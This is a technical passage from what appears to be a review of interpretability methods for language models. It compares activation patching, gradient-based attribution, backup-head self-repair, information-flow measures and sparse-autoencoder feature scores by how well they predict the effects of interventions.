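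The choice of altered prompt therefore matters a great deal. When the prompt only swapped the two names, the noising and denoising rankings of the heads had a correlation of 0.92. With three different names the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. The closer agreement does not make the swapped prompt better, because a head that ranks second under noising with three different names falls outside the top 26 when the names are only swapped.

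The effects of patching different heads are also not additive. Patching the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit disabled, the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so patching them too recovered some of the margin.

Programs compiled into transformers with Tracr usually don't have this problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negligible interactions in 99 of the 129 programs in the *InterpBench* collection. This is another reason why compiled programs are too easy a test.

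### What gradients save

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching approximates all of these runs at once:

estimated effect = (original output − replacement output) · gradient of the margin

One backward pass calculates the gradient, the margin's rate of change, for every head. Each pair of prompts therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and the backward pass takes about as much computing as two forward passes.

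The table compares the compute each method needs on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The figures are based on 100 pairs of prompts for the interventions and 1,000 prompts for an observational measure.

| Method | Approximate cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Exact patching of every head | 102,600 |
| Attribution patching | 400 |
| Recording activations for an observational measure | 1,000, plus the cost of estimation |

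Gradients can approximate the effects of interventions with little compute, which largely removes the main argument for observational measures, that they take less compute. An intervention also gives a result from a single pair of prompts, while an information estimate needs many prompts to be meaningful. Observational measures keep a clear advantage only when researchers have recorded activations but nobody can rerun the model.

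Even exact patching needs far fewer runs than there are links. One patched run shows the change in every later head, so 132 runs per prompt cover all 9,504 possible links in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. These runs measure total effects, including those that pass through other heads. To isolate a direct link, the researcher also has to hold the heads in between at their original values.

Attribution patching can be badly wrong where the network is strongly nonlinear. Suppose the margin is tanh(3h), and patching changes h from 1 to 0. The margin falls by 0.995, but attribution patching estimates a fall of only 0.03 because it uses the gradient at h = 1, where the curve is nearly flat. Averaging the gradient over several points between 1 and 0 would correct this.

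*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on 15 combinations of model and task by patching the heads that each method ranked highest and scoring the damage, where 1 equals the damage from patching every head. Exact patching averaged 0.64, a form of attribution patching 0.56, and a version with averaged gradients 0.51. The approximation loses some accuracy, but not enough to justify using observational measures to save compute.

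### When other heads take over

Removing a component can have little effect because later components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this with a small model in which a component x copies an input u, and the output is y = x + f. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged under both self-repair and erasure. In self-repair, f is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x is set to 0, so y stays at u. In erasure, f is always −x, so y is always 0.

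Gong and colleagues report that removing the three main name-mover heads in GPT-2 small changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Recorded activity does not solve this problem, because a backup that is inactive on every prompt has zero entropy and so scores zero on every observational measure. Gong and colleagues prove that a head's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can all fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

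Their own method removes the main heads first and then measures how much each remaining head's ablation effect has grown. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure dropped to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the model is disturbed. The method requires the researcher to already know which heads are the main ones.

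*Slaying the Hydra* instead prevents the compensation by holding some later heads at their original values while patching earlier ones. This is like holding back the second of two rocks thrown at a bottle. When both are thrown and the first breaks the bottle, the first throw seems to make no difference, because the second rock would have broken the bottle anyway. When the second rock is held back, whether the bottle breaks depends on the first.

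As groups, the backup heads initially scored 0.74 and the main name movers 0.14. Averaging over many choices of which later heads to hold fixed raised the main name movers' score to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60.

The team also trained a program to find important sets of heads. On its slowest task with Llama 3.1 8B, this took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. With one setting per model, the heads it selected scored 0.65 for damage, barely above the 0.64 for heads found by patching one at a time. Holding every eligible later head fixed lowered the scores on two of the three models. Although self-repair is a real problem, it did not make one-at-a-time patching much worse at finding important heads on these tasks.

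Whether a head counts as a backup can also depend on the intervention. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working. That study replaced outputs with those from another prompt, while Gong and colleagues replaced them with zeros.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found that even the same procedure can give a head different roles in different runs. They multiplied each head's output by a trainable gate between 0 and 1 and adjusted the gates together to improve the model's predictions. They then repeated the fit twice, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. They counted a head as helping with the task if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close. On grammar tasks, about 70% of heads in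 Llama 3 models passed this test in at least one of ten runs, but at most 1.5% passed in all ten. The models apparently contain many different sets of heads that can do the task well enough, so whether a particular head matters may have no fixed answer.

### Activations that never occur naturally

Patching can create combinations of values that the network never produces on real prompts. Suppose two activations, u and v, are always both 1 or both −1, and a later neuron outputs ReLU(u − v − 1). This neuron outputs 0 on every real prompt. If a researcher copies u = 1 from one prompt into a run where v is −1, the neuron outputs 1 and may change the answer. The effect is real, but it depends on a neuron that plays no part in how the network handles ordinary text.

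*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such unnatural activations across a wide range of methods, and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews the evidence that patching can succeed through a dormant pathway, although researchers disagree about how often this happens. The remedies it lists include resampling activations from real prompts, choosing replacements that distort the network least, and training a second model to move altered activations back towards natural ones. In the example above, resampling u alone would not help, because the unnatural part is its combination with v.

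In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Pearl's three levels to match claims to evidence. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
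| Overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
| On one prompt, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change works for this run | The change works on other prompts |

Transfer entropy between two heads belongs in the first row, and most ablation studies belong in the second. Joshi and colleagues consider claims at the third level largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their view seems too strong for a fully specified change to an activation, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with that change, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had recognized a request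 as harmful, because nobody knows exactly which activations to change.

### Measuring interventions in bits

Ablation results come in the units of the chosen output, such as logits. Information theorists have proposed measures that express the effect of an intervention in bits. Ay and Polani, whose 2006 preprint appeared in a journal in 2008, define the information flow from A to B as

I(A→B) = Σ p(a) p(b|do(a)) log₂ ( p(b|do(a)) / p*(b) )

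Here p*(b) is the probability of b averaged over all the forced values of A. The result is the mutual information A and B would have if a researcher set A at random, with each value occurring as often as it normally does. For the barometer needle and the storm, the information flow is zero.

The measure also works for the two bits that swap places, where using a longer history reduced transfer entropy from 1 bit to 0. Suppose a researcher sets Y at step 2 to the result of a new coin flip, *c*.

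| Step | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *b* |
| 2 | *b* | *c* (forced) |
| 3 | *c* | *b* |

X's value at step 3 is *c*, so the information flow from Y to X is 1 bit. Conditioning on any number of X's recorded past values does not change this, because neither *a* nor *b* gives any information about *c*. If each bit instead repeated its own earlier value, the record would be the same but the flow would be 0.

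The researcher must not force X's past, however. Ay and Polani also define a version that forces other variables to fixed values, and they report a flow of 1 bit when X and Y swap bits and X's whole past is forced. By their formula, that result holds only for a history of one step. With two or more, forcing X at one step fixes Y at the next, so Y can't vary and the flow is 0.

More generally, *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) notes that the value depends on which other variables the researcher forces. To measure only the direct flow, the researcher must force enough of them to block every indirect path. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) adds that forcing variables this way cannot reproduce the direct and indirect effects of mediation analysis, which give a mediator the value it would have had on another input.

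Janzing and colleagues intervene on a link instead of a component. They cut the link from X to Y and feed Y's end of it with values drawn at random from X's usual distribution, while everything else still receives the real X. The strength of the link is the divergence between the original probabilities and those after the cut:

strength = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ ( p(y|x,z) / Σ p(x′) p(y|x′,z) )

Here z stands for Y's other direct causes, and the inner sum runs over the random values x′. In the swap, the source's value and the target's next value always match, giving two equally likely combinations. After the cut, all four combinations are equally likely, so each original combination is half as probable as before and the strength is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The formula uses only the target's direct causes, so there is no history to choose.

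In a transformer, this amounts to resampling ablation of a single link, and it has the same difficulty with backups. Janzing and colleagues describe a receiver that takes a majority vote of several copies of a bit. With three copies, cutting one link has no effect, so each link has a strength of zero, but the three links together have a strength of 1 bit.

In a deterministic network, if B's output is a continuous function of its inputs, random replacements almost never reproduce that output exactly, so nearly any link that affects it has infinite strength. Using the model's next token as the target avoids this problem, because the model gives each token a probability and the divergence is normally finite.

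Ay later questioned whether any measure based on disturbing a system describes the information flow in the undisturbed system, and proposed a measure that needs no intervention. This objection matters less to someone who wants to predict the effects of changing a network.

### Choosing the values to impose

Any information measure based on interventions needs a distribution over the values the researcher imposes. Suppose a component detects a rare word, and outputs 1 on one prompt in 100 and 0 on the rest. The table gives the information flow from this component to two targets, one that copies its output and one that takes the AND of its output and an independent fair bit.

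| Values imposed on the component | Flow to a copy (bits) | Flow to an AND gate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies, 1% ones | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Equal numbers of zeros and ones | 1 | 0.31 |
| Whatever mix gives the highest flow | 1 | 0.32 |

The links are the same in every row. Natural frequencies show how much influence the component has on ordinary prompts, and the last row, known as the channel capacity, shows how much it could have. Janzing and colleagues prefer natural frequencies, partly because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from limited data. That reason is weaker in a neural network, where a researcher can set a rare value as often as needed.

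*Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Marrow, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) measures effective information, which is the mutual information between layers when one layer is set to values spread evenly over their possible range. It tracks this quantity layer by layer during training, along with whether the connections become more sensitive to their inputs or more degenerate, meaning that different inputs lead to the same output.

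Effective information describes the connections themselves because the imposed values do not depend on the training data. Its score therefore does not change with the set of prompts. But spreading the imposed values evenly ignores the relationships between neurons in real activations, so much of the score may come from states that the network never enters. For continuous activations without noise, the score still depends on bin size.

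*IBCircuit* uses the language of information theory but is closer to ablation than to these measures. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, mix noise into every attention head at once:

new output = λ × original output + (1 − λ) × noise

The noise follows a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the head's activations. Training adjusts a separate λ for each head to keep the model's predictions close to the originals while limiting how much information gets through. The heads with the highest λ form the circuit. A second version applies the same idea to links. The method needs no altered prompt, and it can account for joint effects because all the heads change together. Bian and colleagues report that on the name task and one other, it found circuits that were smaller and reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully than those from competing methods.

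Bian and colleagues base their training objective on the information bottleneck but replace its mutual information terms with bounds that are easier to calculate, so a head's λ is not an amount of information in bits. Adding independent noise to each head can also produce unnatural combinations of activations. And if either of two heads is enough to preserve the answer, training can keep one and mask the other with noise, so the original model may still use a head with a low λ.

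## Do observational scores predict what an intervention will do?

Observational scores can predict the effects of interventions, but not reliably. One information measure moderately predicted which connections mattered in networks with a few neurons, but was nearly useless in a somewhat larger network. In language models, gradients have predicted the effects of ablating features far better than a probe fitted to recorded activity did.

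*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) was motivated by brain stimulation. Surgeons had begun implanting electrodes in the brain's reward circuit to treat conditions such as depression and addiction, and a measure based on recordings might help them choose where to intervene. Recordings of the whole circuit were too scarce to test this, so the team trained small artificial networks on biased data. They then tried to weaken the connections that made a network's decisions biased and keep those that made them accurate.

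### Information about a named message

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover introduced the measure in *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2020). They objected that Granger causality and transfer entropy do not show what an influence is about. In some feedback systems, the larger Granger influence runs in the opposite direction to the message. Their framework therefore starts with a specified message, M, such as the picture an animal sees, and looks for the components that carry information about it. They chose to keep it observational because measures based on intervention require the ability to change the system.

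The 2021 version gives each neuron V in a network the score

F(V) = max over S of I(M;V|S)

where S is any set of other neurons in the same layer, including the empty set. The maximum gives full credit both to XOR pairs, which score zero without conditioning, and to duplicates, which score zero when conditioned on each other.

The maximum has drawbacks too. If one neuron carries a random bit B and another carries M XOR B, the first contains only noise but still scores 1 bit, so the scores in a layer can add up to more than the entropy of M. The number of sets also doubles with each extra neuron, from 4 per neuron in a layer of three to what would be 2,048 per head in a layer of 12 attention heads.

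To score a connection, the team multiplied the neuron's score by the size of the connection's weight, a step they call heuristic.

They also gave two examples in which the score and the effect of an intervention disagree. In one, a neuron carries a lot of information about M, but all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing it changes nothing. Multiplying the score by the outgoing weight fixes this case, but not one where the next neuron's outgoing weights are zero instead.

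The other example is a gate. Suppose M is a fair bit, W is 0 or −2 with equal probability and independent of M, and the next neuron outputs ReLU(M + W). When W is −2, the output is 0 whatever M is. W provides no information about M, so it scores zero. But removing W, by setting it to 0 on every input, makes the output equal to M and raises the output's information about M from 0.31 bits to 1 bit.

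### Pruning small networks

Venkatesh and colleagues trained 100 networks for each dataset, starting from different random weights. Their synthetic data had three input features, two of which depended strongly on a protected attribute, Z. The networks had one hidden layer of three neurons and had to predict a label, Y, that was independent of Z.

To estimate information, the team trained classifiers to guess Z or Y from the activations and converted their accuracy into bits. For a fair bit, 75% accuracy implies at least 0.19 bits of information. The conditional values are differences between two such lower bounds, so they can be too high or too low.

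The team then gradually reduced the weights of the neurons or connections with the most information about Z relative to Y. They measured bias by how accurately Z could be guessed from the network's decision. Bias fell by almost 10 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 2 points. When they targeted neurons or connections with the most information about Y relative to Z, bias rose, and accuracy held steady before falling. In a further test on census data, random pruning gave results between the two.

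They also removed connections one at a time. The table shows the correlation between a connection's score and the resulting fall in accuracy or bias. A positive value means that removing higher-scoring connections tended to cause larger falls.

| Dataset and hidden layers | Fall in accuracy, first to last layer of connections | Fall in bias, first to last layer of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one layer of 3 neurons | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.47, 0.03 |
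| Census, one layer of 3 | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.52, 0.18 |
| Census, two layers of 3 | 0.57, 0.51, 0.04 | 0.62, 0.48, 0.10 |
| MNIST, five layers of 6 | 0.12, 0.19, 0.11, 0.02, −0.03 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.04, −0.03, −0.12 |

The MNIST network had only 30 hidden neurons, yet the score never explained more than 4% of the variation. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing one connection from a network of this size has little effect. Their switch to a faster, correlation-based estimator, which had worked poorly on the synthetic data, may also have contributed to the low figure. Pruning several neurons or connections at once still gave a trade-off between bias and accuracy similar to that in the smaller networks.

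Some of the correlation may come from the weights rather than the information. All of a neuron's outgoing connections share the same information score, so they differ only in their weights, and removing a large weight usually has a larger effect than removing a small one. Comparing these results with a ranking by weight alone would show how much the information adds. The results for whole neurons are better evidence for the measure because those scores do not include weights.

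### Directions in which the prompts never vary

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen studied the same problem in language models. Researchers often choose a sparse-autoencoder feature because its activity on ordinary prompts tracks some behaviour. They then try to change that behaviour by ablating the feature or by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations.

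In one example, ablating the feature with the highest observational score had less effect than ablating one ranked much lower. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. FDFI, an observational method that scores features while allowing for correlations between them, had selected 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability to 35.3%, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The team picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

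They also proved that recorded activity cannot, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. A small case shows why.

1. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, u and v. On one prompt both are 0 and the output is 2. On another, u is 1, v is 0 and the output is 5.
2. The rule "output = 2 + 3u" fits these recordings. So do "2 + 3u + 100v" and "2 + 3u − 100v", because v was 0 both times.
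3. Any score calculated from the recordings is the same under all three rules.
4. Raising v by 1 has no effect under the first rule, adds 100 under the second and subtracts 100 under the third.

The theorem extends this to any number of prompts and to nonlinear networks. Suppose an intervention moves the activations, on average, at least partly in a direction in which the recorded activations never vary. The recordings are then consistent with an effect of any size, positive or negative.

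This condition was easy to meet in their experiments. They compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most 11 prompts. Eleven points can vary in at most ten directions, while the models' activations have 768 to 4,096 dimensions at each token position. For a typical feature, more than 99.9% of the steering change lay outside the directions in which the recorded activations varied.

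The theorem covers any statistic calculated from the output and the activations at one point in the network, including mutual information between a feature and the output. As stated, it does not cover transfer entropy between heads in different layers, but the same reasoning applies. Two networks with identical activations on every recorded prompt must get identical scores, even if they would respond differently to an intervention.

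The result assumes that the output could depend on the activations in almost any way, but a researcher with the network's weights can calculate the gradient and settle the question. It also doesn't apply once the recorded activations vary in every direction the intervention uses. And it shows only that recordings don't guarantee the right answer. A score could still be a good guide in practice, but experiments would have to test that.

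### Why a probe and a gradient disagree

To compare recorded activity with interventions, Guo and colleagues turned it into a prediction. They fitted a linear probe, a straight line relating the output to a feature's activity, and multiplied its slope by the average change that the intervention makes to that activity. They compared this with the gradient's prediction, which multiplies each prompt's own gradient by the change on that prompt. The difference has exactly three parts:

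probe's prediction − gradient's prediction = slope error + omitted-variable term − covariance term

The table gives one of their examples for each part, and the last column adds the change that actually occurs.

| Source of the gap | Activations on the prompts | Output | Intervention | Probe | Gradient | Actual average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope error | x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
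| Omitted variable | x₁ and x₂ are always equal | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance | x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first row, a line through the two recorded points has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope is 3 at both. In the second, the probe assigns to x₁ an effect that belongs to x₂. In the third, the intervention makes its largest change on the prompt where the output is most sensitive, and the probe does not capture this because it uses only averages.

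The probe is sometimes more accurate than the gradient. In the third row, the probe gives the correct answer, while the gradient's estimate is twice the true effect because the curve flattens as x approaches 0.

### Predicting steering and ablation

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an autoencoder at one layer. They used 11 tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and tested the predictions on 1,755 others.

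When features were chosen for their large probe slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the actual effect of a small steering step. The gradient matched the actual effect almost perfectly, which is close to guaranteed because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

Ablation is a harder test because it removes the feature's whole contribution. Among ablations that had some effect, gradients predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and probes predicted it in 17–35%.

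The probe figures are worse than chance because the team counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe used only the final token position, so it predicted no change for the many features that were active only at earlier positions. By the paper's counts, when the probe and the gradient both predicted a non-negligible average effect, the predicted directions matched for 54% to 85% of features, depending on the model. Averaging activity over all positions removed most of the no-change predictions, but the resulting probes still often predicted the opposite direction from the gradient.

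The team also selected sets of up to ten features by different rules and ablated each set on new prompts. The table gives the average effect in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| How the features were chosen | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Difference between high- and low-output prompts | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
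| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Probe slope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The gradient had larger effects than correlation, the rank test and the probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. Its advantage over FDFI is uncertain, because the interval for the average difference includes zero. FDFI had more data than the other observational rules, so its lead over them may not come from the method itself.

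These results show that several observational scores are poor guides to what an intervention will do. The tests did not include transfer entropy or Granger causality, so the results do not show how well either would predict an intervention's effects.

### Checking what a feature's label means

Other 2026 studies tested whether a feature does what its label suggests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used a toy model with known features. A common test counts a feature as found if one of the autoencoder's dictionary entries closely matches its direction. All 22 features passed this test in a well-trained autoencoder, but two of the matching entries never became active when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing.

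Bal's abstract gives a figure of up to 77% (17 of 22 features) for a degraded autoencoder. This is misleading because only about 11% of that autoencoder's features passed the matching test. In a more controlled rerun, 18 passed and three of those were inactive. A check on GPT-2 found one inactive entry among seven matches, too few to estimate a rate.

The well-trained autoencoder had inactive entries because the toy model had stored two features as opposite directions on one line, and the autoencoder learned a single entry for both. That entry became active only for the feature on the positive side. Ablating it did not affect the other feature, but steering with it in the negative direction did. For five such pairs, steering moved the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. A component can therefore show no effect under ablation and still be an effective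 place to intervene.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength of steering. In Qwen3-1.7B, the texts that most activated one feature suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Based on the label, amplifying the feature should have produced more disclaimers, but at a high strength the model gave none. At half that strength, it wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Gemma 2 2B made a similar switch more cleanly, from disclaimers to a collective "we".

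They also found three features that they could suppress one at a time while leaving recipes and car-repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three together replaced much of the content with placeholder text. An automatic check found placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the team disturbed the activations by the same amount in random directions.

### Screening first and intervening second

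Like Mechanistic Validity, Venkatesh and colleagues propose screening with recordings and confirming by intervention. They would stimulate the brain areas that look most promising. This makes sense for a brain, where interventions can be irreversible and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of sites.

Testing the links that pass the screen removes false positives but can't recover the real links that the screen rejected. In the earlier example of a transformer with 50 real links between heads, a screen as accurate as transfer entropy was in the motion-detection circuits would cut the links to test from 9,504 to 765, but would lose 13 of the 50 real ones. Checking a sample of the rejected links would not help much, because a sample of 500 would include, on average, fewer than one of the 13.

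The missing links would tend to involve gates, dormant backup heads and heads that cancel each other, because all of these can score zero on recorded activity. Confirming candidates one at a time also misses groups like the three features in Qwen.

In a transformer, gradients usually screen features better with similar compute. Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that FDFI can produce a useful shortlist but not rank the features on it. They steered each shortlisted feature by an amount equal to its highest natural activation. The gradient ranked the most responsive feature first in 16 of 28 cases, and FDFI did so in 3, about as many as expected by chance.

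Gradients become less accurate as the change grows. When the team steered by five times the highest natural activation, the gradient was off by more than half for 65–74% of the shortlisted features, and it picked the most responsive one in only 5 of 28 cases. Gradients can also miss a gate. In the ReLU(M + W) example, the output is flat when W is −2, so the gradient predicts that removing W will do nothing. Averaging the gradient over several values of W between −2 and 0 reveals the effect, but can still miss a dormant backup head.

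Recorded activity is better for detecting a concept than for changing how a model uses it. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared six ways of finding a direction for a concept chosen in advance, such as gender, across 15 tasks and ten language models. Directions based on activation values were best at detecting the concept, while directions based on gradients were best at changing the model's output. Most of the gain from gradients remained when they were used to intervene on activations instead of editing the model's weights.

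Screening with recorded activity is most useful when gradients are unavailable or hard to define. For example, a researcher might want to know which attention heads affect whether a long answer is correct. Correctness is a yes-or-no result that depends on many sampled tokens, so it has no simple gradient, and testing every head by intervention would mean generating many answers per head.
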